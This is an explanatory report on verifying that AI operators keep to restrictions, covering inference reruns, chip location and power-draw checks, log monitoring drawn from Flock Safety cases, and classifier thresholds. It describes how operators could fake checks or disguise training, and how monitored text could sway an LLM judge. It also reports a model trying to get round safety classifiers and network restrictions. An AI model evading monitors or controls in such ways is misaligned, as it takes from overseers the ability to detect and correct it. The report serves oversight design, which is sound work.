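Since the answer already exists, the overseer can process all its tokens at once, typically three to five times as fast as generating them. It averages the differences over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs on various chips. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on three models, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest.

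Other methods compare numbers from inside the model, which carry more information than the finished text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save the 128 largest values in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the internal values into a short random summary.

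| Method | What the operator supplies besides the prompt and answer | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Settings and seed | Almost always detects 4-bit quantization from 300 tokens; subtler compression takes about 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation-DiFR | A short summary of internal values | Almost always detects 4-bit quantization from 2 tokens; subtler compression takes up to about 20 |
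| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | No false alarms and no misses in its own tests |
| Cross-entropy, the average improbability of the answer under the approved model | Settings, but no seed | Needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect quantization |

For both DiFR methods, "almost always" means a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues scored the methods at thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. At a 1% rate, an overseer that tested one batch a month would wrongly suspect an honest agency about once every eight years.

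TOPLOC's perfect result is less impressive because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at how much honest runs differed, then reported that those runs stayed within them. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. Internal values also don't prove where the text came from. An operator could write an answer by hand, run it through the approved model and submit valid values. Cross-entropy is even easier to fake, because an operator can adjust the temperature of a compressed model until its average matches the approved model's.

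Token-DiFR did worse with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, when the honest runs came from different types of chip. In that case it couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although it could do so with a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same chips and software. One widely used program for running models differed from the others about as much as a compressed version of the model did. The agency's contract should therefore name the chips and the software as well as the model. These tests also don't establish how well the method works on the largest commercial models.

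If the agency had switched to a compressed model for all its work, checking 20 random answers of 300 tokens each would probably reveal it. But a manager might use an unapproved model only for the 100 profiles, and a small random sample would probably miss them all. It would be better for the supplier to rerun every search for a person who has no open case. The supplier can also run these requests through the approved filter. If the filter refuses a request that the agency's system answered, the filter was probably off at the time.

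To rerun a request, an overseer needs the original prompts, the case files as the tool read them, and a record of the settings. A request that was never logged can't be rerun. A mathematical proof that the computation was correct could in principle replace the rerun, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a single 2,000-token answer.

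### Measuring where a chip is

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a chip responds to a signal within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter.

A quick response is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Operators can delay a response, so a slow one proves very little. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, but it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. That only places the chip within 1,000 km, which wouldn't exclude the neighbouring countries in the welfare agency's case. The supplier would need measuring stations close to the server room, since a response within 1 millisecond places the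 chip within 100 km.

The chip has to sign its reply to the location check. Otherwise a cheap computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Someone who physically extracted the chip's key could still fake the reply, so the location check has the same weakness as attestation.

Location currently matters most for US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher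 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Even if it becomes law, the Act may not lead to any measurement of signal delay. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose among several mechanisms, including on-site inspections. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, criticises the text for specifying only "periodic" inspections, because an operator that knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the department could still make its inspections unannounced.

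The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

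Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install on their own servers, reports where the company's chips are. At first customers could decline to use it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI computing) based outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites but has announced no penalties.

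According to Nvidia's description of the attestation, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and a service run by Nvidia compares them with reference values, daily or on request. This shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. It doesn't identify the AI model, and it works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip. Nvidia's description doesn't explain how the software establishes the location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia developed a method based on network delay and data from the chips, and that the company doesn't automatically receive the location from every customer.

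Someone in a forbidden country can use a chip in a permitted one. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent computing abroad without importing any components. An overseer needs the host's customer records to find out who is renting.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A limit on scale usually applies to *training*, which creates or changes a model, rather than *inference*, which uses a finished model to answer requests. The basic evidence is a count of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters in the chip that record clock cycles or a similar measure. If a licence allows 10^24 operations for a training run and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second, a thousand chips would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. But the same chips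 could spend those 29 days answering requests, so the overseer also has to know whether they were used for training or inference.

Training and inference leave different physical traces. When many chips train a model together, they usually all compute a step, exchange their results, update the model and repeat. Power use rises and falls with each step, and the exchange causes regular bursts of traffic between the chips. Inference follows users' requests and is less regular. An overseer could therefore look for training in data from power meters, network switches or the chips themselves.

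*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements of the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From these, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external power meter to the chip's own usage data because an operator can falsify or replay that data. Having the chip sign the data would make this harder, though an operator with physical access might still obtain the signing key.

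One power meter for a whole data centre is simpler to install than a meter for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used readings of total power, taken at least twice a second, and tracked the rhythm of training in them as it drifted. Their method detected at least 96% of the training runs that an operator had declared as inference, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The data centres were simulated, and cooling equipment and other customers in a real one may disturb the signal in ways the simulation left out.

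Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still detected at least 87% of these disguised runs, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of innocent ones. In small experiments, disguising the training this way also took between 93% and 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. A licence holder that tried to hide a 29-day run this way might need two to three and a half months, which would give the overseer many more days to detect it.

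Power data is better for checking a limit on large training runs than for checking the agency's condition. If the agency retrained its model on one machine over a weekend, the building's electricity meter might not show it, and the supplier would need a meter on that machine. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may look more alike in future, and that models can become more capable by using more computing when they answer. A cap on training would not restrain an operator that improved its model's capabilities this way.

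### What the hardware cannot show about purpose

The agency could pass every test even if a caseworker misused the model. For example, a caseworker could enter the number of an open case to get a summary of the files on her neighbour. The measurement, location and power draw would be the same as for a colleague who needed those files to decide the claim, and a rerun would reproduce the summary.

Attestation can show that an unaltered filter prompted for a case number and that an unaltered logger stored it. If the software also checks the number against the case register, the supplier can be fairly confident that the case was open and that the neighbour was a party to it. Someone still has to read the entry alongside the caseworker's other searches and her assigned work to find out whether the case was the reason for the search or only an excuse.

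## Finding violations in the record

Reading every entry in the welfare agency's log would keep 111 people busy full-time, so software has to select which entries people look at. The selection methods differ mainly in how much of the record they use at once. A keyword search checks a few words of one request, while a comparison across accounts can cover everything the caseworkers did in six months.

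| Method | What it could catch at the welfare agency | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and keyword lists | A profile of someone who has a file but no open case | A profile of someone who appears only in other people's files |
| Classifier on single requests | A request for a man's debts, job and relatives, in wording nobody had listed | Five small questions that add up to a profile |
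| Language model that reads whole conversations | The five questions, if the caseworker asks them in one session | The same questions spread over several weeks or several colleagues |
| Comparison across accounts and time | Repeated searches for one person, by one caseworker or several | A single forbidden search |
| Random sample read by people | Kinds of violation that nobody had thought of | Most violations, if they are rare |
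| Test requests planted by the overseer | Faults in the other methods | Violations that don't resemble the tests |

### Fixed rules and keyword lists

A fixed rule compares fields in the log and gives the same result every time. The agency's main rule could flag any answer that combines information from two or more files about someone without an open case, unless a supervisor approved an exception. The rule doesn't depend on wording or motive, and a caseworker who disputes a flag can check it against the case register.

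But the rule depends on the person's number in the agency's files, and some people have none. A landlord who never claimed benefits might still appear in the files of three tenants, with his address, his debts and the names of his relatives. A caseworker could compile a profile of him from those files, and the rule would miss it because he has no number. Suppose 30 of the month's 100 forbidden requests concern people like him. Even with a complete log, the rule would find only the other 70.

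Searching prompts for words such as "landlord" or "ex-husband" might find some of the 30, but it would also flag a caseworker who asks whether a landlord has confirmed a claimant's rent. Keyword searches are more useful in a field where users have to state their purpose, as long as they state it honestly. US police have to fill in such a field when they search licence-plate cameras, and their logs have become public.

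### The Flock Safety logs

Flock Safety is a US company whose roadside cameras photograph passing cars. Its software uses AI to read licence plates and recognise other features, such as a roof rack. Police can search the data from their own cameras and from those of any agency that shares its data with them, which may be thousands of agencies across the country.

The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, in force since January 2024, bars camera operators from giving plate data to "any state or local jurisdiction" for enforcing laws that interfere with abortion and other reproductive care, or laws that allow the detention or investigation of people because of their immigration status. Before receiving plate data, an agency from another state must declare in writing that it won't use the data for either purpose.

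Officers have to enter a reason for every search. At the time, Flock's log recorded the reason, the officer, the agency, the time, the plate and the number of camera networks searched, but not the results. A nationwide search left an entry in the log of every network it reached, so one small police department's log could include searches by officers across the country.

Anonymous researchers obtained the police log from Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to the news outlet 404 Media. The outlet's May 2025 article *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal officials or that seemed to concern immigration. Officers had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking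 local police to search for it. Some states allow their police to do this, so a search could be lawful where the officer worked but still use Illinois cameras in a way that Illinois forbids.

The Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, announced similar findings in June. Outside agencies had searched Mount Prospect's cameras 262 times for immigration-related reasons between mid-January and the end of April, according to *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025). The village's police had set up the system so that these agencies could search without making the written declaration.

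The purpose of a search can be disputed even when the logged reason is explicit. A Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras in several states for a woman and logged the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Flock Safety (2025) maintains that her family feared she was hurt and that the sheriff's office treated her as a missing person. But *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) cites later reporting that law enforcement had considered charging her.

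In August 2025 Giannoulias's office audited a sample of 12 local agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had access to Illinois cameras through a pilot programme with Flock. Giannoulias called this a clear violation and ordered Flock to end the access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. Flock then paused its federal pilots nationwide. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), conceded that some of the company's earlier public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. Flock had learned the facts by reviewing its own audit logs, which it could have done before making the statements.

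The audit established that CBP had access, but it is less certain that the access broke the law. The statute names state and local jurisdictions and doesn't mention federal agencies, so whether there was a violation depends on how Giannoulias reads it. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Flock disagreed with his reading. The law also sets no specific penalty. Soon afterwards, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park had given CBP access through a system from another company, Motorola, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

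Washington state also limits how far its police may help with immigration enforcement. Researchers at the University of Washington requested records from 48 agencies there and compared each department's log of outside searches with its list of agencies it shared data with. Searches by the US Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, appeared in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. The Border Patrol made thousands of searches across the state between May and August 2025.

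The reason listed in some of those entries was "immigration", but in others it was only "investigation" or "targeting". A keyword search would have missed the vaguer entries. The researchers found them because Flock's software, not the officer, fills in the name of the searching organisation. They could not establish how the Border Patrol had gained access because the records didn't show whether the departments had ticked a box that allows nationwide searches.

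Some departments had apparently never looked at their own logs. The city of Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying it had no records because it had never run either of Flock's audit reports. Five other cities argued that the log of outside searches was not a public record because they had not reviewed it. The first outsider to read such a log could therefore quickly find violations that the department had never reported.

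The organisation field is unreliable when people share a login. Wednesday Journal, the local newspaper in Oak Park, Illinois, reports that an account belonging to the Palos Heights police searched Oak Park's data 28 times in January 2025, with "immigration violation" as the reason. The user was an agent of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, so the log had the right purpose but the wrong person. 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* reports that a Palos Heights detective had given him the password but did not know about these searches. The news site Unraveled identified the agent from group-chat messages it obtained through a records request. In August 2026 Flock Safety made multi-factor login compulsory, which should make it harder to use a borrowed password.

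### Vague reasons and thinner logs

Some officers revealed violations by typing candid reasons for their searches, probably because they saw nothing wrong with them or didn't expect outsiders to read the log. Many others never entered an informative reason. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, lawyers found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly entered nonsense syllables without anyone noticing.

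Flock responded to the Illinois findings by removing 47 agencies' access to the state's data and adding a keyword filter. Since 12 June 2025, the filter has excluded Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contains a term that suggests a forbidden purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the filter relies on officers to label their own searches accurately. The civil-liberties group ACLU (2026) reports that officers soon got round it. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, which makes the reasons easier to count, but officers can still give a false one just as easily.

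Blocking searches based on the reason field also makes the field less useful for detection. If fewer entries mentioned immigration after June 2025, officers might have made fewer such searches or might have stopped admitting to them, and the log doesn't show which. An overseer can keep a word list useful for longer by checking the finished log against it and not telling users which words are on it, but this doesn't stop forbidden searches from going ahead.

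The logs then became less informative, partly for a good reason. Several police departments had released logs without removing the licence plates, and the website HaveIBeenFlocked collected data on more than 2.3 million plates from them. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, these releases exposed people the police had searched for, as well as active investigations. A police intelligence centre near Houston warned that people might use the website to retaliate against officers, and advised officers to give vague reasons for their searches. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’ About Why They Use* reports that the centre offered no evidence for this warning.

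In late 2025 Flock cut the information a department receives about outside searches of its cameras. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* reports that departments no longer see the officer's name, the licence plate or the search filters. By March 2026 a typical public entry contained an identifier, a time, the number of networks searched and a word such as "invest", according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*. To learn more, a department has to contact the searching agency and quote the identifier.

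HaveIBeenFlocked campaigns against Flock's cameras, but it is right that leaving names and plates out of the search logs weakens oversight. Without them, an outside reader can't see that one officer has searched for the same car forty times. The site's founder, van Pelt, says in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that citizens had used the fuller logs to find suspected stalking by an officer in Joplin, which the department had missed for fourteen months. Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code that stayed the same across searches, which would have hidden identities but preserved such patterns.

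The less detailed logs still reveal some users. A January 2026 log from Ball State University in Indiana shows 38 immigration searches by Florida's wildlife conservation police. The officers most likely recorded the searches openly because Florida encourages its officers to work with ICE. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that each search covered more than 5,000 networks. Later in the year, a Chicago reporter obtained logs of more than 23,000 searches by the city's police between May and July. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD’s Flock database access* says the city had paid for access through a third party, without a public hearing or a vote.

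### Classifiers on single requests

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden. The classifier then scores each new request by how closely it resembles the forbidden examples. Unlike a keyword list, it can use a request's meaning to detect violations that contain no suspicious words. For example, a good classifier should score "Who does the man at 14 Canal Street live with, and what does he owe?" higher than a question about a claimant's rent.

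A classifier takes little enough compute to run on all 1,000,000 requests, but examples to train it on are hard to find. If only one request in 10,000 is forbidden, the agency may have a few dozen confirmed cases after a year, and the developers will have to write the rest themselves. The classifier then learns to recognise the violations they imagined, which may not be the ones that caseworkers commit.

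It also works only from the text it receives, so the agency should give it each person's status in the case register along with the prompt. Even then, it would miss a profile built from several small questions.

### Language models that judge whole conversations

A language model can read all of a caseworker's questions in a session together and compare them with the restriction. To judge a conversation, it needs three things:

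1. The exact wording of the restriction and the agreed definitions, such as when a search becomes a profile.
2. Some cases that people have already decided, including borderline ones.
3. The full conversation, with the files the tool opened and the case status of each person named.

The overseer should have the model output a yes-or-no verdict, the entries that support it, and any missing fact that would change it. A human reviewer can then check the result in a minute or two. In the example of the landlord in the tenants' files, the output might cite entries showing that the caseworker gathered details of the landlord's debts and family ties from three files, and note that the verdict depends on whether a supervisor had approved the search.

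This method doesn't require thousands of labelled examples, and the agency and the supplier can correct a misunderstanding by rewriting the instructions. It costs more than a classifier but far less than human readers. The month's 4 GB of log text is about a billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 to process at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The agency could reduce this by sending the model only conversations that a rule or a classifier had flagged.

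A language model's verdicts on logged conversations are only a reason to investigate. The model may judge the same conversation differently each time, so the overseer should test it on already decided cases it has not seen, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. If the monitored tool runs on the same model, both may misread a request in the same way. The conversation may also contain text written to influence the verdict, so the judging model should not be able to change the log or close an alarm.

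A longer conversation doesn't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as whether a caseworker opened her neighbour's file out of curiosity.

### Patterns across accounts and time

Some violations stand out only because they are repeated. On 30 November 2026 prosecutors in Saline County, Illinois, charged a former sheriff's deputy over 11 searches of Flock's system in January and February. NPR Illinois' *Saline County Sheriff’s Office suspends use of Flock system after deputy charged* (2026) reports that he is accused of repeatedly looking up the same licence plate, up to four times in a day. A single search could be police work, but several in a day for the same private car would need an explanation.

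The sheriff's office found the searches in an internal audit and asked the state police to investigate in October, about eight months after the last search. In West Chicago, Illinois, a 2026 review found suspected misuse from late 2024 and early 2025, according to CBS News' *West Chicago police officer accused of misusing Flock cameras, city reviewing system*. The Institute for Justice also lists a Louisiana deputy who searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. His office fired him after a reporter asked about it. A monthly list of the plates each officer searched for most often would probably have exposed him within weeks.

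Flock introduced a tool called Audit Assistance in April 2026 that looks for unusual search activity and alerts a supervisor. Kantra (2026) reports that a Georgia sheriff credited it with uncovering misuse by three former deputies. Flock is making the tool compulsory by 1 January 2027, and it will lock out flagged users until their department has reviewed the searches. From then on, officers must also link each search to a case in their records system, according to Rankin and Lauer (2026). A linked case is more useful than a typed reason because a reviewer can compare the search with the case file.

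The alert goes to the officer's own department, which doesn't help if the suspect runs the department. State police are investigating allegations that the former police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, used the cameras to track someone and ordered his staff to help him search police records unlawfully (NPR Illinois, *East Peoria primed to expand Flock as neighboring Creve Coeur deals with*, 2026).

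At the welfare agency, software should compare each employee's searches with those of colleagues who do the same job, because a fraud investigator may properly search for fifty people a day and a receptionist for none. It should also group searches by the person they concern. Suppose a manager asks five caseworkers for one fact each about a landlord. Each caseworker's searches would look normal, but grouping them would show that five people with no shared case had looked up the same man within a week.

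### Coordinated accounts

Grouping by account can fail when one organisation uses many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using many fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, in breach of its terms and regional limits. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. The method, *distillation*, trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this lawfully with their own models, so the alleged violation lay in who sent the requests and what they did with the answers.

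Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. Many of the requests also looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that seem to act together, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

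The accusation rests on three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Anthropic infers that the accounts belonged together from similarities in their behaviour, which it looks for with classifiers and other software. It relied on technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms to connect the accounts with particular companies. The purpose of the requests is the hardest to establish from a log, because a company might also send many similar prompts to test a rival's model. The strongest evidence of purpose concerns MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

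Outsiders could not check any of this from what Anthropic published. The company said it made each attribution "with high confidence", but its post includes no logs, list of accounts or estimate of how often its methods wrongly link unrelated customers. The post also doesn't name the firms that supplied corroboration. Anthropic competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for export controls, which it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's claims.

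None of this makes Anthropic's claim implausible, since only the supplier could see the traffic from all the accounts. But readers of its post have to trust its count, whereas readers of the Danville log could count the entries themselves and ask the police about them. Anthropic could have let an independent auditor examine a random selection of the 24,000 accounts in confidence, along with some innocent accounts for comparison. The auditor could then have reported how many of the links the evidence supported without revealing how Anthropic had found them.

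### Random samples read by people

All the methods so far look for violations that their designers expected. People who read randomly chosen entries may notice a kind that nobody had described, such as a caseworker using the tool to screen tenants for a friend. They can also check the software without bias, as long as they read both entries it passed and entries it flagged, without knowing which are which.

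Random sampling works well for common violations but poorly for rare ones. Giannoulias's office found CBP's access by examining only 12 agencies. If half of the state's agencies had been affected and the office had chosen at random, the chance of picking no affected agency would have been one in 4,096. At the welfare agency, where one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that there were fewer than about 3,000 violations that month (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 30,000 requests and find no violations, which would take 500 hours.

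Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily from the part of the log where violations are likely. Suppose software finds 5,000 answers a month that give personal details of someone without a file number, and these include the 30 profiles that the fixed rule missed. A random 1,000 of the 5,000 would contain about six of those profiles, enough to reveal the gap in the rule. The agency should still take part of its sample from the whole log, because its guess about where the violations are may be wrong.

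### Test requests planted by the overseer

A list of detected violations doesn't show how many went undetected. Garrett Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the reported cases of misuse were evidence that Flock's audit logs worked. His claim has some support, because police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after Flock's audit function alerted the department to improper searches. But as the ACLU replied, nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tools might be catching 95% of them or 5%. No independent body has evaluated the audit tool.

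An overseer can measure this by submitting forbidden requests on purpose and counting how many the monitoring flags. At the welfare agency, the test would go as follows:

1. The supplier and one trusted official add invented people to the case files, so that no test exposes anyone's private information.
2. The supplier writes 20 requests for profiles of these people, some blatant and some split into small questions.
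3. It gives the hash of the list to an outside party, so that neither side can later change which requests were tests.
4. Over several weeks, someone submits the requests through ordinary caseworkers' accounts.
5. The supplier compares the list with the alarms.

If the monitoring flags 14 of the 20 planted violations, it catches about 70% of such requests, although with so few tests the true figure could be from 46% to 88%. If reviewers confirmed 70 real violations in the same month, the estimated total would be about 100, assuming that real violations are as easy to detect as planted ones. They may not be, because the supplier can only plant violations it has thought of.

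The law rules out this method for some restrictions, as it did for child abuse images in the Grok case. Tests also become useless once the people being monitored can recognise them. If the agency's managers are under suspicion, they shouldn't know which requests are tests or when to expect them, so the contract has to give the supplier the right to run tests without the managers' help.

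## False alarms, missed violations and where to set the threshold

Most classifiers give each request a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which a request raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted requests. At the welfare agency, where only one request in 10,000 is forbidden, even a good classifier will raise far more false alarms than true ones.

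### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the agency's classifier catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. In a month it will flag 95 of the 100 forbidden requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged requests that are violations, is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone:

precision = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

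Here c is the share of violations that the classifier catches, f is the *false positive rate* (the share of permitted requests it wrongly flags), and b is the *base rate* (the share of all requests that are forbidden). With the agency's numbers, this is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0094.

Catching every violation would raise precision only to 1%, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 8.7%. The base rate matters just as much. If one request in 100 were forbidden, the original classifier's precision would be 49%.

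Base rates as low as the agency's do occur. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure excludes attempts the monitoring missed, so the true rate may be higher.

### Adding a second check

The agency could have a language model read the whole conversation behind each alarm before a person reviews the alarm. If the model keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 true alarms and 200 false ones, a precision of about 30%. At 15 minutes per alarm, their work falls from about 2,500 hours a month to 71, but the number of missed violations rises from 5 to about 14.

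This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so that the language model is no more likely to flag a permitted request that the classifier wrongly flagged than any other permitted request. But both may misclassify a question about a claimant's household as a profile, because both react to the same names, debts and family ties. If the agency measured the 2% on ordinary permitted requests, the language model would wrongly flag about 20,000 requests over the whole log. These could include all 9,999 of the classifier's false alarms, in which case the extra check would remove none of them. If it kept 30% of them, reviewers would receive about 3,000 false alarms, and the precision would be under 3%.

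Shared errors are less of a problem for the number of violations caught. If both checks miss the same difficult cases, the language model will keep more than 90% of the violations that the classifier flagged, and up to 90 violations could reach the reviewers instead of 86.

The agency can test independence rather than assume it by running the language model on 500 alarms that reviewers have already dismissed and counting how many it keeps.

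Checks that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal numbers while the model writes. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks. But the comparison used attempts to defeat the safeguards, so it covers only missed violations, and false alarms may overlap more. The agency could get different information by comparing each alarm with the caseworker's assigned cases, which are not in the conversation text.

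### What a clean sample shows

If 1 in 10,000 of the agency's requests is a violation, reviewers have to read about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance that n requests include no violations is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

If they find no violations in a sample of n, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, by the *rule of three*. There could still have been violations. If the month had 33, a sample of 30,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.97^33).

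The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 80%, they must read about 37,400 requests to reach the same confidence. To catch profiles built from several small questions, the agency should randomly select people rather than requests, and have reviewers read everything the tool was asked about each person within 24 hours.

Spreading the work over a year, at 2,500 requests a month, makes it manageable. But the result then describes the whole year, so a manager who ordered profiles only in March could easily go unnoticed.

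### Published error rates

AI companies publish some error rates for the classifiers that guard their models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's early system. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. With classifiers for chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of the attacks kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few for a precise estimate.

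Cunningham and colleagues built the successors. They tested the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a *shadow deployment*, where the software recorded what it would have refused without refusing it. They also paid people to attack each version, and classed a breach as "high-risk" if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions.

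| Version | High-risk breaches per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, another for answers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier for everything, a larger one for what it flags | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe for everything, then the probe and a classifier together | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

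The probe in the final version passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. With that false positive rate and a 95% catch rate, the welfare agency would have about 500 false alarms a month and a precision of 16%. The agency probably couldn't achieve these rates, because requests to profile a landlord don't stand out from ordinary traffic the way requests for help with a nerve agent do.

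The breach rates are harder to use. They measure successes per attempt by people trying hard to breach the system, not the share of ordinary violations it would miss. The final figure also rests on a single breach in about 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms for Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request for Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in the company's early data. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests.

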